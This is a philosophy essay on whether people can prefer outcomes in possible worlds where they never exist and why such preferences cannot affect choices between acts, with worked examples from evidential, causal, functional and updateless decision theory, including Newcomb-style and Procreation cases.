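"There is peace" and "x lives in a peaceful world" are now different functions. Applied to the pacifist, the first gives a proposition that is true at a peaceful world where he doesn't exist, and the second gives one that is false there. The crusader and the cosmically squeamish person can therefore want different things, as Nolan said. Wanting peace is no longer the same as wanting to live in a peaceful world, so Lewis's comparison with the snob fails.

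Propositions also regain some of their importance, because the function captures what two people in the same state of mind have in common, but the proposition it yields for each of them determines which worlds would satisfy that person. John Perry had already proposed a scheme for belief with two objects, one that depends on who the believer is and one that doesn't. Lewis granted that it worked as well as his own but doubted that the extra complexity had any benefit. It seems that one benefit could be an account of desires about worlds without the desirer.

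### Desires about particular people

Neil Feit also thinks that the property theory can survive the non-existence problem. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his version of the theory, in *Belief about the Self*, adds the restriction that the properties people ascribe to themselves cannot contain or entail particular individuals. Feit holds this because he thinks two people who are alike molecule for molecule must have the same beliefs, even if they live among different things. The object of Sadsack's desire therefore cannot be the proposition that Sadsack does not exist, because his double would have to desire the same thing. Turner's function for "x does not exist" obeys the restriction, because we need to mention Sadsack only when we ask which worlds fit the desire.

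Turner's repair is enough for a desire for world peace, but desires about other people, such as one's own parents, need something more. On Feit's account, a man who says that London is not pretty ascribes to himself the property of being acquainted, in a way tied to the word "London", with a city that is not pretty. Lewis similarly explains beliefs about a particular thing in terms of the believer's relation to it. Nolan prefers that his parents be happy together in a world where he is never conceived. If the content of that preference is something like "x is the child of a happy couple", it is false at every world without Nolan, even on the revised account of fit.

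One remedy is to use the relation only to pick out the two people in the actual world, and then ask how those same two people fare in the world without their son. This gives the right result and should also be acceptable to Lewis, who thought that beliefs about particular things depend partly on facts outside the believer's head.

### Desires with conditions

Another view is that a desire for peace does not apply to worlds without the desirer. Some desires do seem to lapse in certain circumstances. In the article *Desires*, Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue that every desire involves two propositions, an object and a condition. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about the article, gives the examples of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas and a man who wants an ice cream later if he still feels like it. If there is no Santa, or the man loses interest, the desire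 seems neither satisfied nor frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley call such a desire cancelled. An ordinary, unconditional desire has a condition that is true in every world.

A desire could also be conditional on E, the proposition that the agent exists. The table compares this desire with four others in the same four worlds as before, using the outer notion of truth.

| Desire | Agent, peace | Agent, war | No agent, peace | No agent, war |
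|---|---|---|---|---|
| That there be peace | satisfied | frustrated | satisfied | frustrated |
| To live in a peaceful world | satisfied | frustrated | frustrated | frustrated |
| That if I exist, there be peace | satisfied | frustrated | satisfied | satisfied |
| For peace, on condition that I exist | satisfied | frustrated | cancelled | cancelled |
| Not to exist | frustrated | frustrated | satisfied | satisfied |

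The first four desires agree about the worlds that contain the agent. The desire to live in a peaceful world ranks both worlds without her equally with the one where she lives with war, and the desire that there be peace if she exists ranks both equally with the one where she lives in peace. Only the desire with a condition leaves the worlds without her out of the comparison, so it best describes the woman who has no preference about worlds she doesn't live in.

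If every desire were conditional on the existence of the person who has it, there would be no disinterested preferences. But a person can want something for a world in which she never exists, even though she would want nothing in that world. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, makes a related point about what Derek Parfit called desires "conditional on their own persistence", such as a passing desire to swim when the moon rises. Everything that anybody desires is desired only if somebody desires it, so this trivial fact cannot be what makes some desires conditional. If Alice wants a David Bowie song at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it even though she no longer wants anything. Her case is only an analogy, since a world in which she has died still contains her, but it shows that a desire can concern circumstances in which the desire itself no longer exists.

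A universal condition would also bring back the problem about Sadsack. His desire not to exist would be frustrated in every world where he exists and cancelled in every world where he doesn't, so it could never be satisfied.

Shaw doubts that we need cancelled desires. On what he calls the standard view, a desire has a single proposition as its object, and it is satisfied if that proposition is true and frustrated otherwise. McDaniel and Bradley object with cases like Tom's. Tom wants to eat and then loses the desire. The standard view implies that his earlier desire is satisfied if he eats anyway, to avoid offending his host, and frustrated if he goes to bed without eating. McDaniel and Bradley find both results plainly wrong.

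Shaw replies that "satisfied" can mean either that what the person wanted is true or that the desire ended in the normal way, as hunger does when someone eats enough. In the second sense, a pill that removes hunger does not satisfy it, and neither does eating when a person's appetite is insatiable. When Tom eats to please his host, his desire to eat is satisfied in the first sense but not in the second, because his hunger has already gone. The two verdicts about Tom therefore do not contradict each other.

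The reply is more convincing about the meal Tom eats than about the one he skips. If Tom goes to bed, Shaw has to accept that Tom's desire went unsatisfied in both senses. It seems more natural to say that the desire lapsed, as McDaniel and Bradley do. Shaw admits that their account may have other advantages, and says he is no supporter of the standard view.

Shaw does not discuss people who never exist, but his distinction helps with them too. In a peaceful world where the woman who wants peace never exists, no desire of hers comes to its normal end, because she never has any. This may be why it sounds odd to call her desire "satisfied" there. It is still true at that world that there is peace, which is what she wants.

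Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue in *Getting what you want* that a desire for something need not be satisfied in every world where that thing is true. A man who wants the rain to stop may not get what he wants if it stops because the planet loses its atmosphere. Similarly, a woman who says "I want peace" may or may not mean to include peaceful worlds without her, and we cannot tell from her words alone whether her desire is conditional on her being there. People probably differ in this, and disinterested preferences are possible as long as some people's desires lack this condition.

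### Accepting the result or giving up the theory

Lewis could also have accepted that nobody has preferences about worlds in which they don't exist. Nolan thinks modal realism might have led him to this view. If all possible worlds exist, learning that the Axis lost means learning which of them one is in, and it is hard to see how wanting the Axis to have lost could be anything but wanting to be in a world where it did. Lewis once wrote that he had "no idea" whether he had a certain desire that was impossible to fulfil, because it was so disconnected from anything he might think or do. He might have said the same about Sadsack's desire, although Nolan believes such desires do affect how people behave.

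Nolan suggests that the difference between the crusader and the snob gives people who aren't modal realists one more reason to reject Lewis's picture of possible worlds. The difference may not support that conclusion, because a modal realist can use Turner's functions by saying that "x does not exist" is true at any world that contains no counterpart of x. He can then represent a preference among worlds without him, even if he finds it hard to say why anyone would have one.

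Other philosophers deny that we need properties as the objects of attitudes. They reject de se exceptionalism, the view that attitudes about oneself pose a special problem for theories on which attitudes are about propositions. One argument for exceptionalism is based on how people act. If a bear attacks Ann, she and her friend may both believe that a bear is attacking Ann, and both want her to survive, but she curls up in a ball and he runs for help. In *Attitude and action*, Lin (2022) argues that traditional theories can easily accommodate cases like this. Cappelen and Dever (2017) defend explanations of action that mention no first-person attitudes. They point out that a single successful explanation of this kind would refute the claim that such attitudes are essential for action.

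If propositions are enough, the non-existence problem disappears. The pacifist's desire is about the set of all peaceful worlds, and Sadsack's is about the set of worlds without Sadsack. Nolan expects that reducing attitudes about oneself to attitudes toward propositions would avoid the problem, but he warns that it would bring back the difficulties that led people to look for an alternative to propositions. Successfully explaining one action would not remove those difficulties, because Dan and Ed want the same thing while lying in their hospital beds, whether or not either of them acts on it.

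One could also use both kinds of object, plain propositions for peace and centred worlds for not being Dan. The pacifist's preference is then straightforward, but Sadsack's may not be. Suppose that Sadsack has lost his memory and, without knowing who he is, wishes that he had never existed. The plain proposition that Sadsack never existed is the wrong object for this wish, because for all he knows Sadsack is the man in the next bed. A set of centred worlds is also wrong, because every centred world has someone at its centre, and he wishes there were no one there. Turner's function for "x does not exist" works, because Sadsack can have it in mind without knowing his own name, and when applied to him it picks out exactly the worlds that don't contain him.

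## Why an agent cannot act on a world that lacks it

Even if the humanitarian can prefer peace to war in worlds where she never exists, this preference will not help her decide what to do. Nolan concedes this about ordinary decisions, because people know that they exist when they choose, and so take every available outcome to be one in which they exist at some time. He writes that the choice of whether to be part of the world at all "was made for us already".

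This argument depends on what the chooser knows, but a stronger one depends only on what it is to act and so applies even to someone who doubts her own existence.

### Doing anything entails existing

An option is a proposition about what the agent does, such as that she posts a letter. She cannot post a letter without existing, so she exists in every world where she posts one. The same is true of refusing to post it or staying in bed, which are also things she does. It is true even of choosing to die, because a world in which she dies also contains her life up to then. If she leaves her house to a charity, the charity gets it after her death, but the act she chose was signing a will. So every option A of hers is a subset of E, the set of worlds in which she exists.

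In evidential decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest desirability. By Jeffrey's rule, the desirability of an option A, D(A), is a weighted sum of the values of the worlds in A. The agent exists in all of those worlds, so the sum has no term, not even one with zero weight, for a world without her. It therefore makes no difference whether she assigns such worlds high values, low values or none at all.

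Causal decision theory uses different weights. As Hájek and Pettit explain, they measure what an act would cause rather than what it is evidence for. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, gives a version that comes to this in the present notation:

U(A) = the sum, over all states S, of C(A > S) × D(A and S).

The states are mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover everything, such as peace and war. "A > S" is the conditional "If I were to do A, S would be the case". Some states, like peace, can hold in worlds without the agent. But the formula uses only the values of propositions of the form "A and S", which are true only in worlds where she does A. She exists in all of those worlds, so her values for worlds without her again do not affect the result.

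Her *credences* about worlds without her also drop out of the evidential formula, because its weights are conditional on her doing A. They may still matter in the causal formula if she isn't certain that she exists. "If I were to post the letter, it would arrive" might be true in a world where she never lives but the post is reliable, so her credence in that world may add to the weight. Her preferences about that world still make no difference.

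The result does require describing an option as something the agent does. "The campaign receives ten thousand pounds" is a mixed proposition, since somebody else might have sent the money in a world without her. If she has any doubt that she exists, its desirability can depend on how she values such worlds. "I give the campaign ten thousand pounds" is not mixed. (Offers to erase the agent from history, and choices of policy, make it less clear what the agent is choosing, and need separate treatment.)

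Some people judge their lives by comparing the world with how it would have been without them. This comparison doesn't change how a person ranks her options by expected value, because it subtracts the same number, the value of the world without her, from each option. It could matter only under some other rule of choice, for example if she settled for the first option that left the world no worse than it would have been without her.

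### Three people and a peace campaign

Suppose a wealthy woman can give a large sum to a peace campaign or keep it. She thinks the public mood is equally likely to be hopeful or grim, and that people like her mostly give when it is hopeful. If she gives, she is 80 per cent confident that the mood is hopeful, and if she keeps the money, only 20 per cent. She also thinks that giving would raise the chance of peace by 0.1 in either mood, from 0.7 to 0.8 if it is hopeful and from 0.2 to 0.3 if it is grim.

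She cares one fifth as much about the money as about the difference between peace and war. The table gives the values she might assign to the outcomes if she were the humanitarian, if she cared only about the worlds she lives in, or if she had Sadsack's outlook.

| | Gives, peace | Gives, war | Keeps, peace | Keeps, war | No agent, peace | No agent, war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 8 | −2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
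| Someone who cares only about the worlds she lives in | 8 | −2 | 10 | 0 | no ranking | no ranking |
| Sadsack | 1.6 | −0.4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The rows are best read as different sets of values that one person might have. Two different women would live in different worlds, so the columns would not mean the same thing for both.

In evidential decision theory, the probability of peace given that she gives is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, and given that she keeps the money it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. With the humanitarian's values,

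D(giving) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5

D(keeping) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.

So she should give. In causal decision theory, the mood counts as equally likely to be hopeful or grim whatever she does, because her gift cannot change it. The probability that there would be peace if she gave is 0.55, and the probability that there would be peace if she kept the money is 0.45. Then

U(giving) = 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × (−2) = 3.5

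U(keeping) = 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 0 = 4.5,

and she should keep it. The two theories disagree here because giving is better evidence for peace than it is a cause of it. The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, in which taking only one of two boxes is strong evidence that it contains a million dollars but does nothing to put the money there.

Under either theory, however, the woman in the second row gets the same figures as the humanitarian, because all four calculations use only the first four columns, where the two rows are identical. Whatever the numbers, if two sets of values agree about every inhabited world and the credences are the same, the sum for each option has the same terms and therefore the same total.

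Sadsack's values for the inhabited worlds are one fifth of the humanitarian's, so his totals are also one fifth of hers. His totals are 1 and 0.6 in the evidential theory, and 0.7 and 0.9 in the causal theory. In each theory he ranks the options as she does, so he gives to the peace campaign if and only if she does, even though he wants above all never to have existed.

### What such a world can do to the agent

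Nothing that happens in a world without the woman can harm her either. A war there kills other people and destroys other people's houses, and peace there doesn't make her any safer. She also cannot learn anything there, since only someone who exists can learn, so any evidence she receives must reach her in a world she inhabits. She can still learn *about* worlds without her while living in her own, as a historian does when working out how the 1930s might have gone differently.

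An agent's absence from a world is enough to establish that she cannot act on it, whether or not other worlds are real places with no causal link to ours. She may still care about that world, even though it cannot affect her. A soldier who dies for his comrades similarly cares about years he will not live to see, though nothing in those years can benefit him in any ordinary way.

### Being certain that one exists

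There is another reason one might think decision theory has no room for preferences about worlds without the agent. Most people are certain that they exist, and Nolan thinks rationality may require this. If a woman's credence in not-E is exactly 0, Jeffrey's rule gives not-E no desirability, because the usual definition of each weight C(w | not-E) is the ratio C(w and not-E) / C(not-E), and both parts of the ratio are 0. Writing the definition as a multiplication does not help, because it becomes

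0 = C(w | not-E) × 0,

and any number at all will satisfy that. Her other credences therefore tell us nothing about the missing one. On the ratio definition, she does not even have a credence that she never existed *given* that she never existed, although the answer should surely be 1.

This problem is independent of the proof about options, because it arises only if she is certain that she exists, whereas the proof works for any credences. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a billion that she doesn't exist. Then not-E does have a desirability, which depends entirely on her values for worlds without her, but those values still make no difference to any of her options.

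An outcome with no desirability is also different from one an agent is indifferent about. An indifferent person ranks two things equally, but here the rule gives no numbers to compare. The rule therefore doesn't support the idea, which Nolan considers, that people should be indifferent between outcomes they are certain will not happen.

The same problem arises for worlds that include the agent. If a man is certain that his wife is dead, the proposition that she is alive also has no desirability for him. One response Nolan considers is to accept this result and call it irrational to want what one is certain is false. The widower's longing would then be irrational, which seems a serious drawback of keeping the definition.

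Nolan also mentions some greater departure from Jeffrey's system, which he doesn't spell out, and "a very minor amendment", which is to allow conditional probabilities even when the condition has probability 0. Philosophers usually consider only conditions with a probability above 0, as *Non-factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (2023) points out, but there are independent reasons for the amendment. Hájek argues that the ratio definition of conditional probability is "mute" about cases that may still have a definite answer. For example, suppose a perfectly balanced pointer can stop at any angle around a circle. The probability that it stops at exactly 90 degrees is 0, and so is the probability that it stops at exactly 270 degrees. Yet given that it has stopped at one or the other, the probability of each plainly seems to be one half.

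The amendment treats C(w | A) as basic instead of defining it by a ratio, and requires only that the multiplication rule hold. Wherever A has a credence above 0, this gives the same answer as before. Where the credence is 0, the rule leaves the agent free to have a conditional credence of her own. (The theory that most mathematicians use, due to Andrei Kolmogorov, allows for cases like the pointer but would not help here. It determines conditional probabilities only up to exceptions whose total probability is 0, and for someone certain that she exists, not-E as a whole is such an exception.)

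Sadsack can now work out how much he would like never to have existed. Suppose he is certain that he exists but thinks that, on the supposition that he never did, the probability of peace is 0.6. Using the values in the table,

D(not-E) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4.

The outside observer reached this figure earlier, but to do so she had to be unsure whether he was ever born. Sadsack's own credence in not-E is still 0, so the amendment does not change the value of any of his options.

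Williams (2010) points out in *Supposition and desire in a non-classical setting* that philosophers use conditional probabilities both for what someone should believe after learning something and for what she believes while merely supposing it. An agent cannot learn that she never existed, so D(not-E) cannot measure how welcome the news would be to her. She has to suppose it, which she can do in two ways. "If it turns out that I never existed" suggests a bizarre deception in which the memories she seems to have are nobody's. "If I had never existed" suggests a world much like ours with one person fewer. Someone who wants the Axis to have lost even in a history without her presumably has the second in mind, whereas conditional credences usually correspond to the first. It might therefore be better to take the weights from conditionals like those in the causal formula, such as "If I had never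 existed, there would have been peace".

When she compares single worlds, it doesn't matter which way she supposes. Supposing that a world is actual gives it probability 1, so its desirability is just its value. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz recommends looking at maximally specific propositions for a related reason, to remove the effect of the agent's beliefs. This shortcut isn't available in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which has no smallest propositions, so anyone working in it needs the amendment more.

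### Desires that cannot guide conduct

The proof may seem to show that there are no disinterested preferences. Lewis and many other philosophers are functionalists, who think that a state is a desire because of the role it plays in a person's mind. A desire for tea, for example, is a state that tends to send someone to the kitchen if she believes the tea is there. If a woman's values for worlds without her can never affect her choices, it is hard to see what it could mean for her to have those values.

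Nolan finds a challenge of this kind in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), where Lewis said he had no idea whether he had a certain impossible desire. Lewis wrote that the desire was "so disconnected from any guidance of conduct" that he couldn't tell how having it would show in his thought or action.

The desire in question was apparently about all possible worlds taken together. Lewis was answering the charge that modal realism makes it pointless to do good. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, quotes him as saying, a page before the remark, that it is "futile" to want the entire system of worlds to satisfy a condition, because the system could not have been otherwise. Roca-Royes (2018), in *Genuine Modal Realism, the Humean thesis and advanced modalizing*, quotes a similar claim from the same page as the remark. The humanitarian does not want anything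 impossible in this way, since there could easily have been a peaceful world without her. But her preference is just as useless for guiding conduct, which was what Lewis complained about.

The objection can be set out in steps:

1. What makes a state a desire for something is its role in producing thought and action.
2. If two people have the same credences and agree about every inhabited world, they rank all their options in the same way.
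3. So the humanitarian and the woman who cares only about the worlds she lives in would always act alike.
4. So there is no difference between their desires.

The argument is weakest in the move to its conclusion. The first step mentions thought as well as action, as Lewis's remark does, but the proof covers only how people rank their options. The two women might still differ in what they feel, notice or say. They might also come to have different beliefs, and then the second step would no longer apply to them.

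### Nolan's evidence

Nolan thinks preferences about worlds without oneself can show in what a person regrets, celebrates and pays attention to. Celebration alone is weak evidence of such preferences. A woman who raises a glass on the anniversary of the Axis defeat is celebrating an event in a world she lives in, and someone who cared only about worlds containing themselves could celebrate just as warmly. The relevant evidence is how she reacts to a history that does not include her.

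One of Nolan's examples is a story in which the Axis wins the war. A reader who thinks she wants the Axis to lose in any world, with or without her, may expect the story to upset her and decide not to read it. If she thought she merely wanted not to live in such a world, she might expect a different reaction. (Nolan adds that the connection may be complicated, because someone might read a story precisely because she wants its contents not to be true.)

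In this example, a preference about worlds without the agent affects a choice only through the reader's beliefs. She is comparing evenings of her own life, some more pleasant than others. Two readers might agree exactly about how good or bad each kind of evening would be and still choose differently, because they make different predictions about how the book will make them feel. The proof does not apply to them, because it assumed that both people had the same credences. Nolan calls the case perhaps "a little too sophisticated", since the difference comes from what the reader believes about her own desires.

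Reactions to stories are also uncertain evidence of what people want. Readers cry over the deaths of characters they would not want the author to spare. A better test would compare two equally vivid versions of the same story, one in which the reader's grandparents meet and she is eventually born under Axis rule, and one in which they never meet. If only the first version troubles her, she probably cares only about the worlds she lives in. If both trouble her equally, her concern more likely extends to worlds without her.

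Nolan mentions resentment of one's parents, regret when thinking about one's existence, and irritation when the subject comes up as signs of a desire never to have existed. But these feelings have other obvious explanations. A man may resent his parents because they treated him badly, and he may dislike talking about his birth because he is unhappy and would rather be happy. The feelings support Nolan's interpretation only if they persist when such ordinary complaints are absent, or if the man explains them by saying he wishes he had never been born.

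Much therefore depends on what people say. Nolan thinks sincere testimony is good but not conclusive evidence if the speaker has no ulterior motive and doesn't seem confused or self-deceived. If a woman says she would want the Axis to have lost even if she had never been born, we can also ask her to compare a short war with a long one in worlds without her, or a war that kills thousands with one that kills millions. If her answers form a consistent ranking that reflects what she cares about elsewhere, it becomes harder to dismiss her original remark as a clumsy way of talking about the world she lives in.

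Her answers might still express a moral opinion instead of a desire. She may believe that a peaceful world without her would be *better* than a warring one, without wanting either. Nolan recognizes the difference and says he means better or worse in terms of how people want things to be. But it is hard to tell a moral opinion from a desire when there is no choice to make.

Whether the difference matters depends partly on how desire is related to beliefs about what is good. Lewis argued against the "Desire-as-Belief" thesis, which says that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He showed that someone who satisfied this thesis could not keep satisfying it while revising her beliefs in the standard way. Hájek and Pettit reply that the thesis can survive if what counts as good may vary with the agent's state of mind. If such a version is true, a rational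 woman who sincerely judges the peaceful world better also desires it more, so her testimony about her judgement is evidence about her desire. On Lewis's view, she could make the judgement without having the corresponding desire.

Nolan also appeals to people's wider concerns. He imagines a woman who hates all intelligent life. She tries to destroy it, denounces it for corrupting nature's harmony, prevents new thinking creatures from coming into existence whenever she can, and says she wants as little intelligence in the world as possible. She does all this in worlds that contain her, but Nolan thinks it could justify us in saying that she would rather never have existed, since she is intelligent herself. Similarly, a man who shows a general hatred of totalitarian dictatorships probably wants the Axis to lose whether or not he exists.

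This is an inference to the simplest account of what someone cares about. The humanitarian's conduct fits equally well with her wanting no war in any world and with her wanting no war only in worlds that contain her. But the restriction to worlds that contain her does nothing to explain her conduct, and it fits badly with the reasons she gives. If she opposes war because it kills children, that reason applies just as much in worlds where she doesn't exist.

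A sceptic could answer that it is simpler to attribute no preferences where no choice could reveal them. Extending a pattern beyond the observed cases is also risky, and Nolan grants that the woman who hates intelligent life might make an inconsistent exception for herself. Still, people usually infer each other's preferences about new cases without waiting for a choice. If someone has fought cruelty to dogs, horses and pigs, it is reasonable to think she would object to cruelty to an animal she has never heard of. Inferring her preferences about worlds without her is the same kind of inference, although no later choice of hers could confirm it.

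Finally, Nolan imagines two people who could each avoid ever meeting poor and uneducated people. One wants there to be no poverty or lack of education, and the other, whom he calls a "cosmic snob", wants only that there be none in their own world. Nolan guesses that the snob is more likely to take the opportunity, though he describes this as a hunch about which desires tend to go together.

Even if he is right, the proof limits what the prediction can show. Someone who avoids the poor does so in a world they inhabit. If the snob and the other person have the same beliefs but choose differently, they must also value some inhabited worlds differently, perhaps because the snob finds contact with poor people unpleasant. The choice is then direct evidence of that dislike. It is evidence that they also differ about worlds they don't inhabit only if we already know that the dislike and this further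 difference usually go together. We could have learned that only from something other than choices, so the prediction also relies on feelings and testimony.

### What a revealed-preference theorist would deny

Some economists and philosophers hold a strict theory of revealed preference, on which preferring one thing to another is just being disposed to choose it. Pettigrew describes a related view, the "preference-first" conception of decision theory, on which only an agent's preferences have much psychological reality. On this view, saying that she has certain credences and values means only that the expected values calculated from them rank her acts as her preferences do.

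On a view like this, the proof makes values for worlds without the agent look like a matter of convention. If one set of values represents a woman's preferences between acts, so does any other set that agrees with it about the worlds she lives in. There would be no fact about whether she was the humanitarian or the woman who ranks only those worlds, just as there is no fact about whether the temperature outside is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

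Pettigrew objects that the preference-first view leaves people with nothing to say in defence of their preferences. When someone asks him to justify a preference, he cites his credences and how much he values the possible outcomes. He therefore favours a "deliberative" conception, on which credences and values are real states that can justify a choice. This conception allows for values that no choice reveals, but it gives no reason to believe in them. When people deliberate, they cite how much they value the outcomes of their acts, and Pettigrew's own utility function covers only those outcomes.

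A strict revealed-preference theorist can accept all the behaviour that Nolan describes, including that the humanitarian is sad when she imagines a war in a world without her and sincerely says she would want peace there. But the theorist denies that this behaviour reveals a preference for peace in that world. Being sad does not involve choosing between options, and saying "I would want peace" shows at most a preference for saying so over keeping quiet.

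This theorist can accept that people have preferences about the past, even though nobody can now choose how the Second World War ended, by appealing to choices a person would have made in other circumstances. If the humanitarian had been a general in 1943, she would have tried to defeat the Axis. But she could not similarly choose between two histories without her, because if she were choosing, she would exist in whichever history came about. The theorist thus has a principled reason to accept preferences about the past and reject disinterested ones.

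The theorist's position is less plausible as an account of what people ordinarily mean by wanting something. The widower wants his wife to be alive, and it would be odd to make this depend on what he would do if he could choose. If the theorist grants that the humanitarian has a lasting state of mind that explains her feelings and answers, and refuses only to call it a preference, then the theorist's disagreement with Nolan is mostly about a word. If the theorist denies that this state exists, the disagreement is more substantial, but she needs another explanation of why the humanitarian answers so consistently about worlds she is not part of.

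## Decisions that bear on whether the agent exists

Someone who believes that she can still choose whether she has ever existed may be wrong about what is possible. But in other cases nobody is confused, and the agent's existence depends on somebody's prediction of what she would do.

### Offers of erasure

In one of Nolan's examples, a charlatan claims to have a time machine that can alter the past. He offers, for a fee, to make the customer never have existed. Nolan expects Sadsack to be more willing than most people to pay. In another example, the humanitarian hallucinates that God offers her a prize if she accepts her own erasure. Her reply may well depend on whether the prize is universal happiness or an Axis victory.

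Suppose that the world is at peace and Sadsack thinks the time machine has a 1% chance of working. He values peace at 2 if he exists and at 10 if he doesn't, so his expected gain is 0.01 × 8 = 0.08, and a fee will seem worth paying if it reduces value for him by less than about that much. The humanitarian values both peaceful worlds at 10 and will pay nothing. If there were a war and the charlatan promised her a peaceful history without her, she might pay too. The woman who ranks only the worlds she lives in assigns no value to a world without her, so she can't calculate an expected gain.

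This does not refute the proof that such values make no difference to a choice between acts, because the customer exists in every world where she pays. "I pay and I never existed" is not true in any world, so Jeffrey's rule has no values to average. Sadsack gets his figure only by substituting a possible world that never contained him for an impossible outcome.

Supposing that history runs twice, first with the customer and then without her, does not make the offer coherent. A world covers all of space and time, so if both runs take place, they belong to the same world, and the customer lives in part of it. If only the run without her takes place, nobody paid the charlatan. Nolan grants that it may be incoherent to believe that a time traveller can change the past from what it was the "first time around", but he replies that the belief is not so obviously incoherent that nobody could hold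 it.

The charlatan therefore gives Nolan a behavioural test for desires that would otherwise never affect a choice. If the humanitarian and Sadsack both believe the charlatan, they will respond differently to the same offer. The test is rough, since a customer may pay because he has confused never having existed with ceasing to exist. It also works only on people who mistakenly believe the charlatan.

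### Creation by prediction

*You're in Newcomb's Box* describes a case that doesn't require such a mistake. It is a post on LessWrong, an online forum that has discussed cases of this kind at length. A trustworthy being called Omega shows you two boxes, each containing $100. You may take both boxes or only Box B, and your choice will have no other consequences. Omega also tells you how you came to exist. A god called Prometheus had many blueprints for human embryos, and he created only the embryos that he guessed would grow into people who would take only Box B in this situation. His guesses were very good, though not perfect.

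Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Prometheus made his decision before you were born, nothing you do now can change it, and $200 is better than $100.

Evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, even though it recommends taking only one in the standard Newcomb problem, where doing so is evidence that the box contains a million dollars. Here, taking both boxes is as good evidence that you exist as taking only Box B, since you cannot take any boxes without existing. If you take both, you learn only that Prometheus made one of his rare mistakes.

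The answer can change if you evaluate a policy instead of an act. A policy specifies what an agent would do in each situation, whether or not the situation arises. "She would take only Box B if Omega asked her" may be true of a blueprint that Prometheus never used. This statement does not entail that she exists, so the proof about acts does not apply to policies.

Suppose Prometheus judges 99 blueprints in 100 correctly. Let existing with $100 have a value of 11, existing with $200 a value of 12, and never existing a value of 0. Someone with the policy of taking only Box B has a 0.99 chance of existing, and someone with the policy of taking both has a 0.01 chance. The values of the two policies are

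one box: 0.99 × 11 + 0.01 × 0 = 10.89

both boxes: 0.01 × 12 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.12.

By this standard, you should take one box. But if you share Sadsack's outlook and value never existing at 20, the figures are 11.09 for one box and 19.92 for both. You should take both boxes in that case, because people who would do so hardly ever exist. So the value you place on a world without you determines which policy you should choose, although it has no effect on a choice between acts.

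The post's author then applies the same reasoning to evolution. People exist because their ancestors had children, and natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants. If you should take one box in the Prometheus case, perhaps you should also have as many children as you can, by immoral means if necessary. The author finds this conclusion repugnant and asks readers to refute it.

Several commenters reply that natural selection does not predict anything. Your parents reproduced, or you would not be here, and remaining childless does not make it any less likely that they did. One commenter compares the case to the "smoking lesion", a standard problem in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, so smoking is a sign of cancer but does not cause it. These replies work because evolution does not depend on what you would decide. They do not apply to Prometheus, who does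 try to predict your decision.

Another commenter, ArisKatsaris, changes the stakes by supposing that Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. ArisKatsaris would take the money, saying that he already knows who he is. Under the policy calculation, anyone who would much rather exist mutilated than not exist should choose mutilation, even if she is certain that she already exists.

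### Schwarz's Procreation case

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses a similar case against functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. The theory tells an agent to ask what would happen if it recommended a certain act to everyone in her position who follows it, rather than what would happen if she performed that act. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who knew that she followed the theory would have foreseen its recommendation, so she should take one box.

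In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. Since he would much rather exist miserably than not exist, the theory recommends that he have children.

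Causal decision theory recommends that he not have a child, because his father has already chosen. Evidential decision theory recommends the same, since he exists whichever option he takes. Staying childless may be evidence that he and his father reason differently, but it cannot be evidence that he was never born. Schwarz concludes that people who follow functional decision theory have much worse lives in this case than people who follow causal decision theory.

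*Defending Functional Decision Theory*, by the LessWrong writer Heighn, assigns numbers to the case. A life without children is worth $1,000,000, a life with children is worth $100,000, and the father's choice matches the son's with a probability of 0.99. Under functional decision theory, having children is then worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and not having them is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. This calculation implicitly sets the value of never existing at zero. If the man valued it at more than about $91,000, he should have no children under the same theory.

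Heighn objects that the comparison is unfair because the father follows functional decision theory whichever theory the son follows, so a son who follows causal decision theory benefits from having a father who reasons differently from him. Heighn therefore proposes a variant in which the father used the same decision procedure as the son. In this variant, followers of functional decision theory have children and are miserable, while followers of causal decision theory almost never exist.

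A commenter objects, "you already exist!" Heighn answers that the decision procedure runs at least once, in the father, and runs again in the son only if it tells the father to have children. If the match between father and son is perfect, anyone who exists to ask the question will have children, which leaves little to decide.

The answer is right about the procedure, but the man in Schwarz's case is asking on his own behalf, and he is the second person to run it. Schwarz also told a different commenter that he never meant the match to be perfect, so a son could exist, refuse to have children, and be better off for refusing. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* says that nobody disputes that some kinds of agent do better on average, but that decision theory is about what it is rational to do, not what kind of agent to be. If so, Heighn's variant shows that it would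 be lucky to come from a family that follows functional decision theory, which is compatible with everything Schwarz claims.

### Choosing a policy before the facts are in

The best-known argument for judging by policies comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. You know that Omega is honest and can predict what you would do. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. Paying now gets you nothing. Yet before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

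According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. Most theories require an agent to revise her credences when she learns something and then choose the best act by the revised ones. An updateless theory instead requires her to choose the policy that was best by her original credences and stick to it.

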